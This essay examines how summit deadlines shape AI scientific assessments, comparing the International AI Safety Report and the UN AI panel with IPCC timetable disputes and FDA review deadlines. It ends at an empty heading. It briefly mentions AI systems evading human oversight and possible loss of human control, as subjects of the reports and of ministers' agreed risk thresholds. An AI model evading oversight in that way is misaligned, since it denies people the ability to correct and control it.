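# How summit deadlines shape scientific assessments of AI

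## How scientific reports on AI came to be timed for summits

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts weigh existing research to inform governments. Governments have long ordered such reports on the ozone layer, the climate and public health, and since 2023 they have also ordered them on artificial intelligence. The International AI Safety Report, a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United Nations has its own assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), with 40 members appointed by the General Assembly.

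Every main report from either source has come out between four and thirteen days before the international meeting for which governments wanted it.

| Report | Released | Meeting | Days from release to opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI | 17 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | 4 |
| International AI Safety Report, first full edition | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 12 |
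| International AI Safety Report, second full edition | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, from 16 February 2026 | 13 |
| UN Panel, Preliminary Report | 1 July 2026 | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July 2026 | 5 |

Publishers named a specific meeting when they announced each report. In *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK government said the interim report would inform talks in Seoul "next week". Its next announcement, ahead of the Paris summit, was titled *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026) was released as input for India's summit "later this month". When the UN (2026) launched the Panel's report, it said governments would hear the findings in Geneva within the week.

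Shorter papers are less closely tied to summit dates. Bengio's team issues Key Updates between full editions, and the two from October and November 2025 did not come right before a summit. Still, in a statement from the International AI Safety Report, Bengio introduced the October paper as a bridge to the full report due before the meeting in India. The release of the UN Panel's first thematic brief, on a security incident involving AI agents, coincided more closely with a major meeting. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel released it on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week.

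### Who orders a report, who writes it and who sets the date

Governments, alone or through an international organisation, commission an assessment, choose its broad subject, fund it and usually nominate or appoint the experts who write it. A secretariat runs the meetings, drafts and review. Governments want the report for a particular meeting, and the host sets the date to suit leaders' diaries, the venue and the rest of the diplomatic calendar. The experts cannot ask dozens of delegations to come a month later because a chapter is not ready. If the work runs late, they have to make up the time by, for example, dropping a question, shortening a round of checking or leaving out a new study.

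The International AI Safety Report illustrates this division. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed at Bletchley to support an independent international report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. A secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) provided operational support. The countries invited to Bletchley, along with the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel to advise Bengio as chair.

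According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate, and the chair had the final say. Governments could comment through their nominees but had no veto. The UK government says that neither industry nor any government influenced the content of the 2025 edition.

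Neither assurance covers the delivery date. In May 2024 the UK government set two targets for the first full edition, the end of 2024 and the summit in France. The report missed the first by four weeks but came out twelve days before the summit. This is only one case, but it suggests that the summit was the firmer deadline. The second edition's link to its summit is even more visible. It opens with forewords by a British minister, who looks forward to seeing it "showcased" in New Delhi, and by the Indian minister whose government was about to host the summit there.

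### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN took longer to reach the same arrangement. Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), that body recommended a scientific panel and a new policy dialogue in September 2024, partly because 118 countries had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. Member states accepted both ideas the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. They settled the details on 26 August 2025 by adopting the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

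Under this resolution, the UN Panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, synthesising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It can also produce thematic briefs where it sees a need. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Governments can give their views to the Panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution contains no procedure for approving the Panel's text.

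The UN's scientific panel on AI must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. The Dialogue must in turn be held alongside existing UN events. In 2026 that is the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit in Geneva, and in 2027 it is a forum on science, technology and innovation in New York. The Panel's deadline therefore depends on events that other UN bodies schedule for their own purposes, without regard to how long the science will take. The Panel's members held their first in-person meeting in Madrid in April 2026 and published on 1 July.

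The Panel will have more time for its next report, but not much. The UN (2026) has announced the second Dialogue for May 2027 in New York, and the Panel owes its first comprehensive report in 2027, which leaves about ten months between the two reports. The date also matters to the Panel's future because the co-chairs of the New York Dialogue are to lead talks among governments on priorities for AI governance, as input to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. During that review, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, member states may decide whether the Panel continues, so a late or disputed report would come at a bad time for the Panel.

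The AI summits that began at Bletchley are separate from the UN's meetings, but the two now fall close together. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*, and Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* names the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028. It is unclear whether there will be a third full edition of the International AI Safety Report, or whether it would be ready for Geneva. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme ("Bridging Innovation and Trust"), two priorities and an estimated cost of about six million francs, but does not mention a scientific report. Timing is also a difficulty, because Bengio, who chaired both earlier editions, now co-chairs the UN Panel with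 the journalist Maria Ressa, and the Panel's deadline falls only weeks before the summit.

### The climate panel as a model

The UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration for the 2025 edition. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. The IPCC reviews published research in cycles of roughly five to seven years and does no research of its own. It does not pay most of its authors.

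Each cycle begins with governments electing a bureau of scientists to oversee the work and agreeing on which reports they want. Experts then draft an outline for each report, and governments approve it. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau selects from among them. Outside experts review the first full draft, and both experts and governments review the second. Finally, delegates meet with the authors to agree, sentence by sentence, the summary for policymakers, which is the short front part that most readers see. Neither of the AI processes has a counterpart to this step, called line-by-line approval. Governments accept the long report behind the summary as a whole.

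An IPCC assessment cycle normally produces three large reports, on the physical science of climate change, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, followed by a synthesis. The sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. Its 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors, who drew on more than 14,000 studies and answered about 78,000 review comments. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the 2024 interim report on AI safety, said his team had about six months to write it.

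The AI bodies borrowed the IPCC's practice of having appointed experts review the literature without prescribing policy, but not its long cycle or government approval. This makes them faster, though it also means that governments have not endorsed the wording of their reports. The IPCC's supporters count such endorsement among its main strengths. A long cycle does not free scientists from the diplomatic calendar either. Since 2024 the IPCC's member governments have disagreed over whether the seventh cycle's reports must be ready for the next global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which ends in November 2028.

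### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

People who study scientific advice usually judge an assessment by three qualities, which David Cash, William Clark and colleagues set out in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* in 2003. An assessment is salient if it is relevant to the decisions its users have to make, credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate, and legitimate if people believe its makers worked fairly, without bias, and with respect for the differing values and interests of those it affects. Cash and colleagues argued that the three are tightly coupled, so efforts to improve one usually weaken the others.

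A report published just before a summit can find its way into ministers' briefings and speeches, whereas the same report a month later would come too late for them. Deadlines are also useful because AI research moves fast, and authors without a fixed date would always have a reason to wait for the next result. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

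However, a report released just before a summit draws attention mainly to its headline findings. The interim report came out on a Friday and the Seoul summit opened the following Tuesday. The UN Panel published on a Wednesday for a meeting that began the following Monday. Few delegates can have read much beyond the summary in one or two working days, let alone consulted their own experts.

A report loses credibility when a fixed deadline cuts the time for searching the literature, checking claims and arguing out disagreements. Fudan University's generally favorable commentary on the UN Panel's first report notes that the members had only a few months and that data on several large questions, such as the effects on jobs, remained thin. The deadline only partly explains these gaps, since an extension would not have produced studies that nobody had yet done. The commentary also credits the Panel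 for listing these subjects as gaps instead of forcing a conclusion. Haste need not lead to error if a report's writers are willing to claim less.

The interim report of 2024 shows most clearly how summit deadlines can weaken a report's legitimacy. When publishing it, the UK government announced that the final version would "now take on evidence from industry, civil society" and a wider range of AI researchers. Delegates in Seoul therefore had a text that had not yet been through that broader consultation. The full edition followed eight months later, after reviewers from those groups had seen it. Publishing an interim text and then a full one is a sensible way to reduce this problem, but it helps only if governments leave their larger decisions until the full one is out.

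Deadline pressure is most likely to show in a finished report's scope, in how strongly it states its findings, and in its evidence cut-off, the date after which it excludes new research. The 2026 edition had a narrower scope than its predecessor, though its chair attributed this to consultation and the arrival of the UN Panel, not to lack of time. The cut-off matters more for AI than for most subjects. Bengio and colleagues reported that within a year, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a human programmer under 10 minutes to ones that take about half an hour. At that pace, a report with a cut-off only a few months before a summit is already out of date when delegates read it.

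## Setting the delivery date

Summit hosts have in effect fixed the date of every main AI report so far. Governments could instead write a fixed interval into a treaty, let the scientists choose the date, or ask for a report whenever the evidence changes enough to matter. Some bodies combine these arrangements. The UN Panel, for example, produces a yearly report for the Global Dialogue and occasional briefs.

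### What speaks for each arrangement

Tying a report's delivery date to a summit guarantees it an audience, because ministers have to say something there, their officials need material, and journalists are already paying attention. But the host can change the summit's theme or date after the experts have started work. No one has to order another report after the summit, which is why the future of the International AI Safety Report is unclear.

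Scientists who choose their own date can fit it to the work, allowing for the length of a proper review and the time unpaid authors can spare. The IPCC used to come close to this, when the co-chairs of its working groups proposed a schedule and governments accepted it. At the IPCC's Lima session in October 2025, the delegate of Antigua and Barbuda called agreement on the timeline a procedural matter that governments do not normally negotiate, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025), which reports from inside the closed meetings. But AI moves so fast that authors without an outside deadline may never feel ready, and a report that comes out after the decision it should have informed is of little use to the people who paid for it.

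In theory, publishing whenever the evidence changes suits AI best, and it gives officials current findings. Bengio's Key Updates and the UN Panel's September 2026 brief on the security incident involving AI agents are steps in this direction. But someone has to decide what counts as a change, and whoever decides can be accused of timing the report for political effect. Officials may also have no meeting at which to discuss an unscheduled report.

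### A fixed interval: Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 6 requires them to assess the treaty's control measures in 1990 and at least every four years thereafter, on the basis of "available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". At least one year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts and set the panels' membership and terms of reference. The panels must report their conclusions through the treaty's secretariat within a year of being convened.

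Together, the two time limits require the experts to report by the time the review begins, but they do not guarantee governments any time to read the report. A panel that started exactly one year before the review and used its full year would report on the day the review opened. Governments that copy the clause for AI should add a minimum gap between the report and the review.

The first round of assessments under the Montreal Protocol went well. The panels reported in 1989, and in June 1990 the parties met in London and replaced their original target of halving the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons with a complete phase-out by 2000. The reports were only part of the reason, because by then field measurements had tied the Antarctic ozone hole to these chemicals and industry was developing substitutes.

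The interval works partly because the parties always have a definite question to answer at the end of it, which is whether to tighten the controls. They can argue about that and about what the panels should study, but they have little reason to reopen the date. AI summits have no list of controls to review, so reports at a fixed interval would only provide material for the next summit. Four years would also be far too long for AI. The UN Panel's yearly report is the nearest equivalent, though it rests on a General Assembly resolution, which is easier to change than a treaty.

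### The dispute over the IPCC's seventh assessment

The IPCC has no clause like Article 6. Its member governments agree a new timetable by consensus in every assessment cycle, so a small group can hold it up, though this hardly mattered for more than thirty years. Governments took between 7 and 23 months to settle the dates in the first six cycles, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff. In the seventh, they still had not settled them after 41 months, as of December 2026. The table also shows how long before the first working group report each agreement was reached.

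| Assessment cycle | Time taken to agree the dates | Month of agreement | First working group report | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 months | June 1989 | June 1990 | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | June 1993 | October 1995 | 28 months |
| Third | 13 months | October 1998 | January 2001 | 27 months |
| Fourth | 20 months | November 2003 | February 2007 | 39 months |
| Fifth | 17 months | October 2009 | September 2013 | 47 months |
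| Sixth | 23 months | September 2017 | August 2021 | 47 months |
| Seventh | 41 months so far | March 2027 at the earliest | April or May 2028 (proposed) | 14 months at most |

Meanwhile, work on the seventh assessment has continued on a provisional schedule, one budget year at a time.

The disagreement began at the cycle's first planning session, in Istanbul in January 2024. Governments decided there to produce the usual three reports in sequence, one from each working group, and to finish with the synthesis by late 2029. They could not agree on when the three reports should appear, either there or at later sessions in Sofia in 2024 and Hangzhou in early 2025. Some governments want all three out before the second global stocktake ends at the UN climate conference in November 2028, while others want at least one to appear later.

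In Lima, the working group co-chairs proposed sign-off meetings in May, June and July 2028. After objections, they proposed a slower schedule with longer review periods and the second and third meetings moved to July and September. Chile, Türkiye, New Zealand and many small island states accepted it. Saudi Arabia and India said it did not meet their concerns and asked for completion in 2029. Grenada's delegate called the revised plan "a compromise of a compromise". The session ended with permission to continue for another year, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had earlier called the worst option.

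Skea left the timetable off the provisional agenda for the next session, in Bangkok in March 2026, because he saw no sign that anyone would change position. India, Saudi Arabia, China, Kenya and others insisted on discussing it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), this caused a different problem because some countries had stayed away and others had sent delegates without a mandate to negotiate. The session closed the item without a decision.

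Many observers saw the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa as the last chance to agree on reports in time for the stocktake. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes how a negotiating group at the session produced seven options and cut them to four. Bomzan wrote it for the Third World Network, a group of NGOs sympathetic to the slower camp.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Reports out before the stocktake ends |
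|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

The delivery date of the physical science report hardly changes from one option to the next. Governments disagree about when to deliver the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions, which bear most directly on who should do what and who should pay.

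Governments ran out of time to choose a delivery date. IPCC chair Jim Skea suspended the session on its last evening. According to Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, the session had already overrun and many delegations from the least-developed countries and small island states had left. It was the sixth failure in a row, and this time governments also went home without a budget for 2027.

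The budget had become tied to the timetable because it has to pay for particular author meetings and reviews, so a government that dislikes a timetable has reason to object to a budget that assumes it. In Lima, Saudi Arabia had already resisted taking note of forecast budgets, arguing that they would prejudge the dates. Without an approved budget, the secretariat could not have spent the money it already had. Governments met again online from 1 to 3 December 2026 and, early on 4 December, agreed on funding for 2027. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they put off the timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027.

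The IPCC's announcement presented this as an agreement that would let all planned work continue. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, told the newspaper *Le Figaro* that the announcement was optimistic and even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting reports that the budget is only partial, and Skea himself called it a "severe compromise".

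Up to 2026, postponing the decision probably favoured the camp that wanted the faster schedule, because authors kept working toward May 2028 while governments argued. The proposals begin to diverge in 2027, when they schedule author meetings and review periods at different times. Skea said in the spring of 2026 that finishing in 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026. That date will have passed before delegates meet in Singapore, and each further month of delay makes the 2029 options more likely, even if no one ever agrees to them.

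### The case for finishing before the stocktake

*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the least-developed countries have pushed for completion in 2028 so that the report can inform the stocktake. In the Paris Agreement, governments promised to consider the best available science when they review their progress, and at the end of the first stocktake in 2023 they invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with the next ones. The stocktake's results feed into the following round of national climate targets. A report published in 2029 would miss that round, and much of it would be old by the next stocktake in 2033. The Dutch delegation told the Bangkok session that late delivery would significantly reduce the assessment's policy relevance.

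Some of the poorest and smallest countries have the most to lose from a late IPCC report. A large country can commission its own climate research, but Australia's delegate pointed out in Lima that states with little scientific capacity depend on IPCC reports to take part in international meetings. If a report is late, other material will take its place. Some of it might be good, such as the UN Environment Programme's annual reports on the gap between targets and emissions, but Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that a delay would also make room for "so-called science".

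Supporters also deny that the faster schedule is rushed. The whole cycle would last about six and a half years, in line with the previous two. Luxembourg's delegates argued that the sixth cycle is a poor comparison because the pandemic slowed it, and that the plan looks normal next to the fifth. Delegates from Saint Kitts and Nevis added that the seventh cycle has fewer special reports to produce. A longer schedule is also harder on authors, who are volunteers and may drop out, and who have more new literature to cover the longer they work.

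### The case for taking longer

India, Kenya, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China have been the most prominent advocates of more time, with support from South Africa, Algeria and others. Their most practical complaint is about the work of reviewing drafts. Each country has an official, the focal point, who collects its comments on every draft. In a small administration, the same few people would have to handle three long reports in succession, with some overlap, while also preparing for the annual climate conference. Kenya's delegates, who called a realistic timeline "a great equalizer", were particularly worried about the report on impacts, which has the most chapters.

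Kenya also argues that a later evidence cut-off would let in more studies by scientists in poorer countries, who find it harder to get their work into journals. IPCC authors can assess only what has come out by the cut-off. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's focal point, has said that the faster timetable leaves developing countries too little time to do research and publish it. If she is right, a report finished in time for the stocktake may contain the least information about the places where people are most exposed.

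Several governments add that the IPCC does not exist to serve the stocktake. China's delegates said that its reports inform policy at many levels, including at home, and Saudi Arabia's said it was improper to compress the cycle to meet external timelines. India's delegates said in Lima that no rule obliges the IPCC to meet a stocktake deadline. Later in the session, Skea cited an IPCC rule that its meetings should be coordinated with related international ones as far as possible. India's delegates and Skea are both correct, but the rule Skea cited is too loose to settle the question.

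In Bangkok, India made what may be the best argument for a slower schedule, and it does not depend on anybody's capacity. Stocktakes come every five years, while IPCC cycles take about seven. Even if the seventh assessment were ready in 2027, India's delegates said, no working group report from the eighth could be ready for the 2033 stocktake. Speeding up one cycle would therefore not fix the mismatch. The IPCC has known about this since at least 2017, when, according to Bomzan, it considered cutting the cycle to five years, extending it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping seven years and writing special reports for each stocktake. The group studying these options could not recommend one.

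The slower camp's two complaints about fairness need different remedies. To relieve overworked reviewers, the IPCC could keep its evidence cut-off and space out the reviews. India suggested something similar in Lima. This would not help a researcher in Nairobi who needs another year to publish. A later cut-off would, but it would also give authors more to read and could bring back the same pressure at the end. A government that wanted to settle the dispute could start by asking each objector which complaint matters more.

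### The charge of deliberate delay

Some participants think the concerns about fairness are a pretext. After the Bangkok session, the French government expressed deep concern about attempts to slow the schedule "arbitrarily". Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that the objectors resemble the group that has slowed talks on cutting emissions in the UN climate negotiations. In Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025), Lisa Schipper, a geographer who worked on the sixth assessment, called the refusal to set a deadline "a clear tactic" for playing down climate science. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting quotes a climate envoy from a Pacific island state, who called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying reports that help save lives.

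The objectors reject this accusation. India's delegates said in Addis Ababa that their position came from "profound concerns" about whether scientists in developing countries could take part meaningfully. Saudi Arabia's delegates made the accusation in return, saying that a select group was letting its political priorities drive the workplan. The objectors can also point out that they were the ones who demanded a discussion in Bangkok. Saudi Arabia warned there that postponement could leave the IPCC without a budget, and seven months later postponement did leave it without one for a few weeks.

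Observers who know the process well tend to see both obstruction and valid concerns. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees obstruction and thinks some countries have an interest in late reports, but she also sees legitimate points about inclusion. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who attended the Lima session for the Quaker UN Office, thought the blocking governments had genuine grievances about equity in climate modelling and about co-chairs who did not engage with their proposals. She was less convinced by their complaints about capacity and holiday periods, because small island states and many of the least-developed countries, which have even less capacity, did not raise them.

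Her comparison is the best evidence for the charge, but it has limits. Burundi, Tanzania and Zimbabwe are poor countries, and they also asked for more time. Nobody outside the delegations can establish motives. It makes more sense to ask what each government would accept in exchange for an earlier date, such as money for extra reviewers, and to see whether its position changes. The longer reviews offered in Lima did not change India's or Saudi Arabia's position, although both said the overlaps they objected to remained.

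The dispute is also excluding the people whose participation both sides cite. The Hangzhou session overran by more than 30 hours, and many small delegations missed the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. The same thing happened in Addis Ababa. Before the online session in December, more than 30 African countries warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad said afterwards that fewer than ten had managed to take part.

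### Does arriving on time buy influence?

Both camps assume that a report delivered on time will change what governments decide. The usual example is the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014. Commentators credit it with informing the central goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which is to hold warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. But negotiators had time to study that assessment. Its last part came out thirteen months before the Paris conference, and in sessions between 2013 and 2015 they questioned IPCC authors about the findings and what a 2°C limit would mean. The small island states had also campaigned for 1.5°C for years, so the science strengthened a demand that already had political support.

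The sixth assessment had a clearer effect on the text of the first stocktake, which ended in Dubai in December 2023. The decision governments adopted there includes the assessment's figures for keeping warming to 1.5°C, among them a 43 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 from the 2019 level. Hare recalls that IPCC authors also attended the workshops beforehand and pushed back when countries made weak arguments. They could do this because all three working group reports were out by April 2022, before the technical discussions started, and the synthesis report came out nine months before the Dubai conference.

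None of the four options for the seventh assessment would repeat this. The technical phase of the second stocktake runs from June 2027 to June 2028, so only the physical science report would arrive during it, right at the end. Even on the fastest timetable, the other two would reach governments in the final political phase. Antigua and Barbuda proposed finishing everything by April 2028, but that is not among the four options. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that the reports should be available by the start of the information phase, which opened in November 2026. Otherwise, he expects some governments to say the report is too big and the time too short. He still thinks publication in 2028 would put much more pressure on countries to agree strong language, though it would not change their basic interests.

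There has been only one stocktake so far, and the IPCC's sixth assessment was ready for it. Because the IPCC has never missed one, the evidence for the value of punctuality is two good examples and no counterexample. In both examples, the last report came out at least nine months before the decision, much earlier than the week before.

### What the AI meetings did with their reports

Officials usually negotiate a summit declaration for weeks beforehand, so a report published only days before the meeting can shape speeches and press coverage but is unlikely to change the declaration. Governments may learn some of the report's content earlier, because their nominees to Bengio's advisory panel see drafts.

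In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, including AI systems that help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. The interim report covered both subjects and described deep disagreement among experts about how plausible a loss of human control was. This overlap does not show that ministers drew on the report, because governments had already raised the misuse of biotechnology and problems of control in the Bletchley declaration six months earlier, before Bengio's team had written anything.

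Paris is the clearest case of a summit neglecting its report. The International AI Safety Report was on time, but after governments commissioned it, the French hosts broadened the summit's agenda from safety to jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. About 60 countries signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The statement praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and looks forward to the UN's scientific panel, which did not yet exist, but it does not mention the report.

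The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 is mainly about spreading access to AI and its economic benefits, and relies on voluntary measures for security and trust. Little in it can be traced to the report's second edition, even though an Indian minister had contributed a foreword. Still, the host government had publicly associated itself with the report, an advantage the report had lacked in Paris.

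The General Assembly's resolution gave the UN Panel the right to present its report at the Geneva meeting in July 2026, so governments could not leave it off the programme. But the resolution provides for a summary by the co-chairs of the Dialogue, not a negotiated declaration in which governments could have included the findings. The Panel's influence will be easier to judge in 2027, when governments negotiate their priorities for AI governance.

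Researchers made some of the most concrete use of the first full edition at a meeting it was not timed for. In April 2025, nearly three months after its publication, about a hundred of them met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They built their list, the *Singapore Consensus*, on the report.

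## What deadlines do to expert judgement: the measured evidence

There appears to be no controlled study of how deadlines affect expert assessments of AI. The effect can't be measured from the reports either, because there is no unhurried report to compare them with. Researchers have tested AI models under time limits. *Late but Valuable* (2026), for example, estimates how much a model's longer reasoning is worth if users discard late answers, but a language model is a poor substitute for a committee.

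Better evidence comes from drug regulation, medical research and bargaining experiments, where people also work to fixed dates and researchers have measured some of the consequences.

### Drug approvals just before the deadline

A company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine in the United States. The FDA had no time limit for its reviews until 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies began paying fees that funded extra reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to decide nine out of ten applications on time. The deadline was 12 months for a standard drug (cut to 10 months in 1997) and six months for a priority drug, which fills a gap in treatment or clearly improves on existing drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out that no law obliges the agency to meet these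 dates. But if it missed too many, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely than others to run into safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the result within months. Carpenter returned to the question with new co-authors and a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), which began with the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped to about a twelfth of that peak. Before 1992, the sixth month had been unusually quiet.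 For standard drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month while the limit was 12 months and in the tenth once it was 10. It is hard to explain this shift by anything except the deadline.

The effect on safety is harder to establish. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest of a sample of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. For the last-minute approvals, the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US label, were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Both estimates are imprecise. The published standard errors imply a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals,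 which are rare events. Last-minute drugs also attracted about 70 per cent more safety alerts. They were somewhat more likely to lose one of their dosage forms, though that difference could be due to chance.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the final steps of a review, when staff settle the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines made them rush the labels and left too little time for advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that advisory committees were less likely to see a drug before approval once the deadlines were in force. Among drugs reviewed under the deadlines, those approved at the last minute also seemed less likely to go to a committee, but this result held in only one of two statistical models.

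### The dispute over the drug data

In *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 paper, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the dataset contains clear errors and that the analysis omits obvious confounding variables, other factors that could produce the same pattern. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they find that the link between deadlines and safety problems is neither robust nor statistically significant. Carpenter's team had already tried to address confounding by matching last-minute drugs to similar ones and rerunning the comparison. They reported that their results varied a little with the method but never turned significantly negative. But matching cannot correct a wrong date, and there were so few withdrawals that correcting a handful of records could change the results a good deal.

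Two other papers lend some support to the comment. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. That comparison could easily miss a problem confined to drugs approved in the last weeks before a deadline, especially since the law also paid for more reviewers. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that priority review and an initial boxed warning predicted later trouble, while most other easily measured features of a review did not. They concluded that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems. Clark Nardinelli, one of the FDA officials who challenged the 2008 article, is an author of all three papers, so most of the dispute is between a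 group close to the agency and a group around Carpenter.

A third group has studied dates that carry no penalty. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) collected approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that 18.6 per cent fell in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. The researchers knew of no regulator with a year-end quota, and the FDA's budget year ends in September. The simplest explanation is that officials like to finish pending work before a holiday or the end of a month or year.

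In the US and European data, drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The US estimate is only weakly significant, though it held after Cohen and colleagues allowed for market size. Reports of side effects are also a rough measure, because popular drugs generate more of them. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that companies time risky applications for a lax December review, or that regulators save difficult cases for the end of the year. When an unusually large share of a year's approvals fell in December, the drugs approved that month had even more problems, which fits with hurried work. Cohen and colleagues do not conclude that the rush is harmful overall, since patients may gain from getting drugs sooner.

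### How far the drug evidence applies to reports

The timing result probably applies to summit assessments too. Experts writing for a summit are likely to leave much of the work to the last weeks, and the December findings suggest that they would do so even without a formal penalty. In both an assessment and a drug review, the last tasks include settling the wording and dealing with outside comments. If the 2012 explanation is right, these are the tasks that suffer.

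The odds ratios for drug reviews should not be applied to scientific panels on AI. A drug reviewer eventually has to approve or reject an application, while a panel can say that the evidence is weak or leave a question open. On the other hand, the UN Panel cannot be late for the Global Dialogue, whereas the FDA can miss its deadline on one application in ten. Congress also gave the FDA money along with its deadlines, which summit hosts do not necessarily do for their experts.

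ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a think-tank summary of an economics study, describes the FDA's breakthrough programme, in which senior regulators advise companies throughout the development of promising drugs. The programme shortened late-stage development by 23 per cent, and the drugs later proved as safe as similar drugs from the ordinary route. Companies with less experience saved the most time between their final trials and their application. So work can go faster without losing quality if experienced people help early, but the study does not show that a deadline alone would have had the same effect.

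### Rapid reviews in medicine

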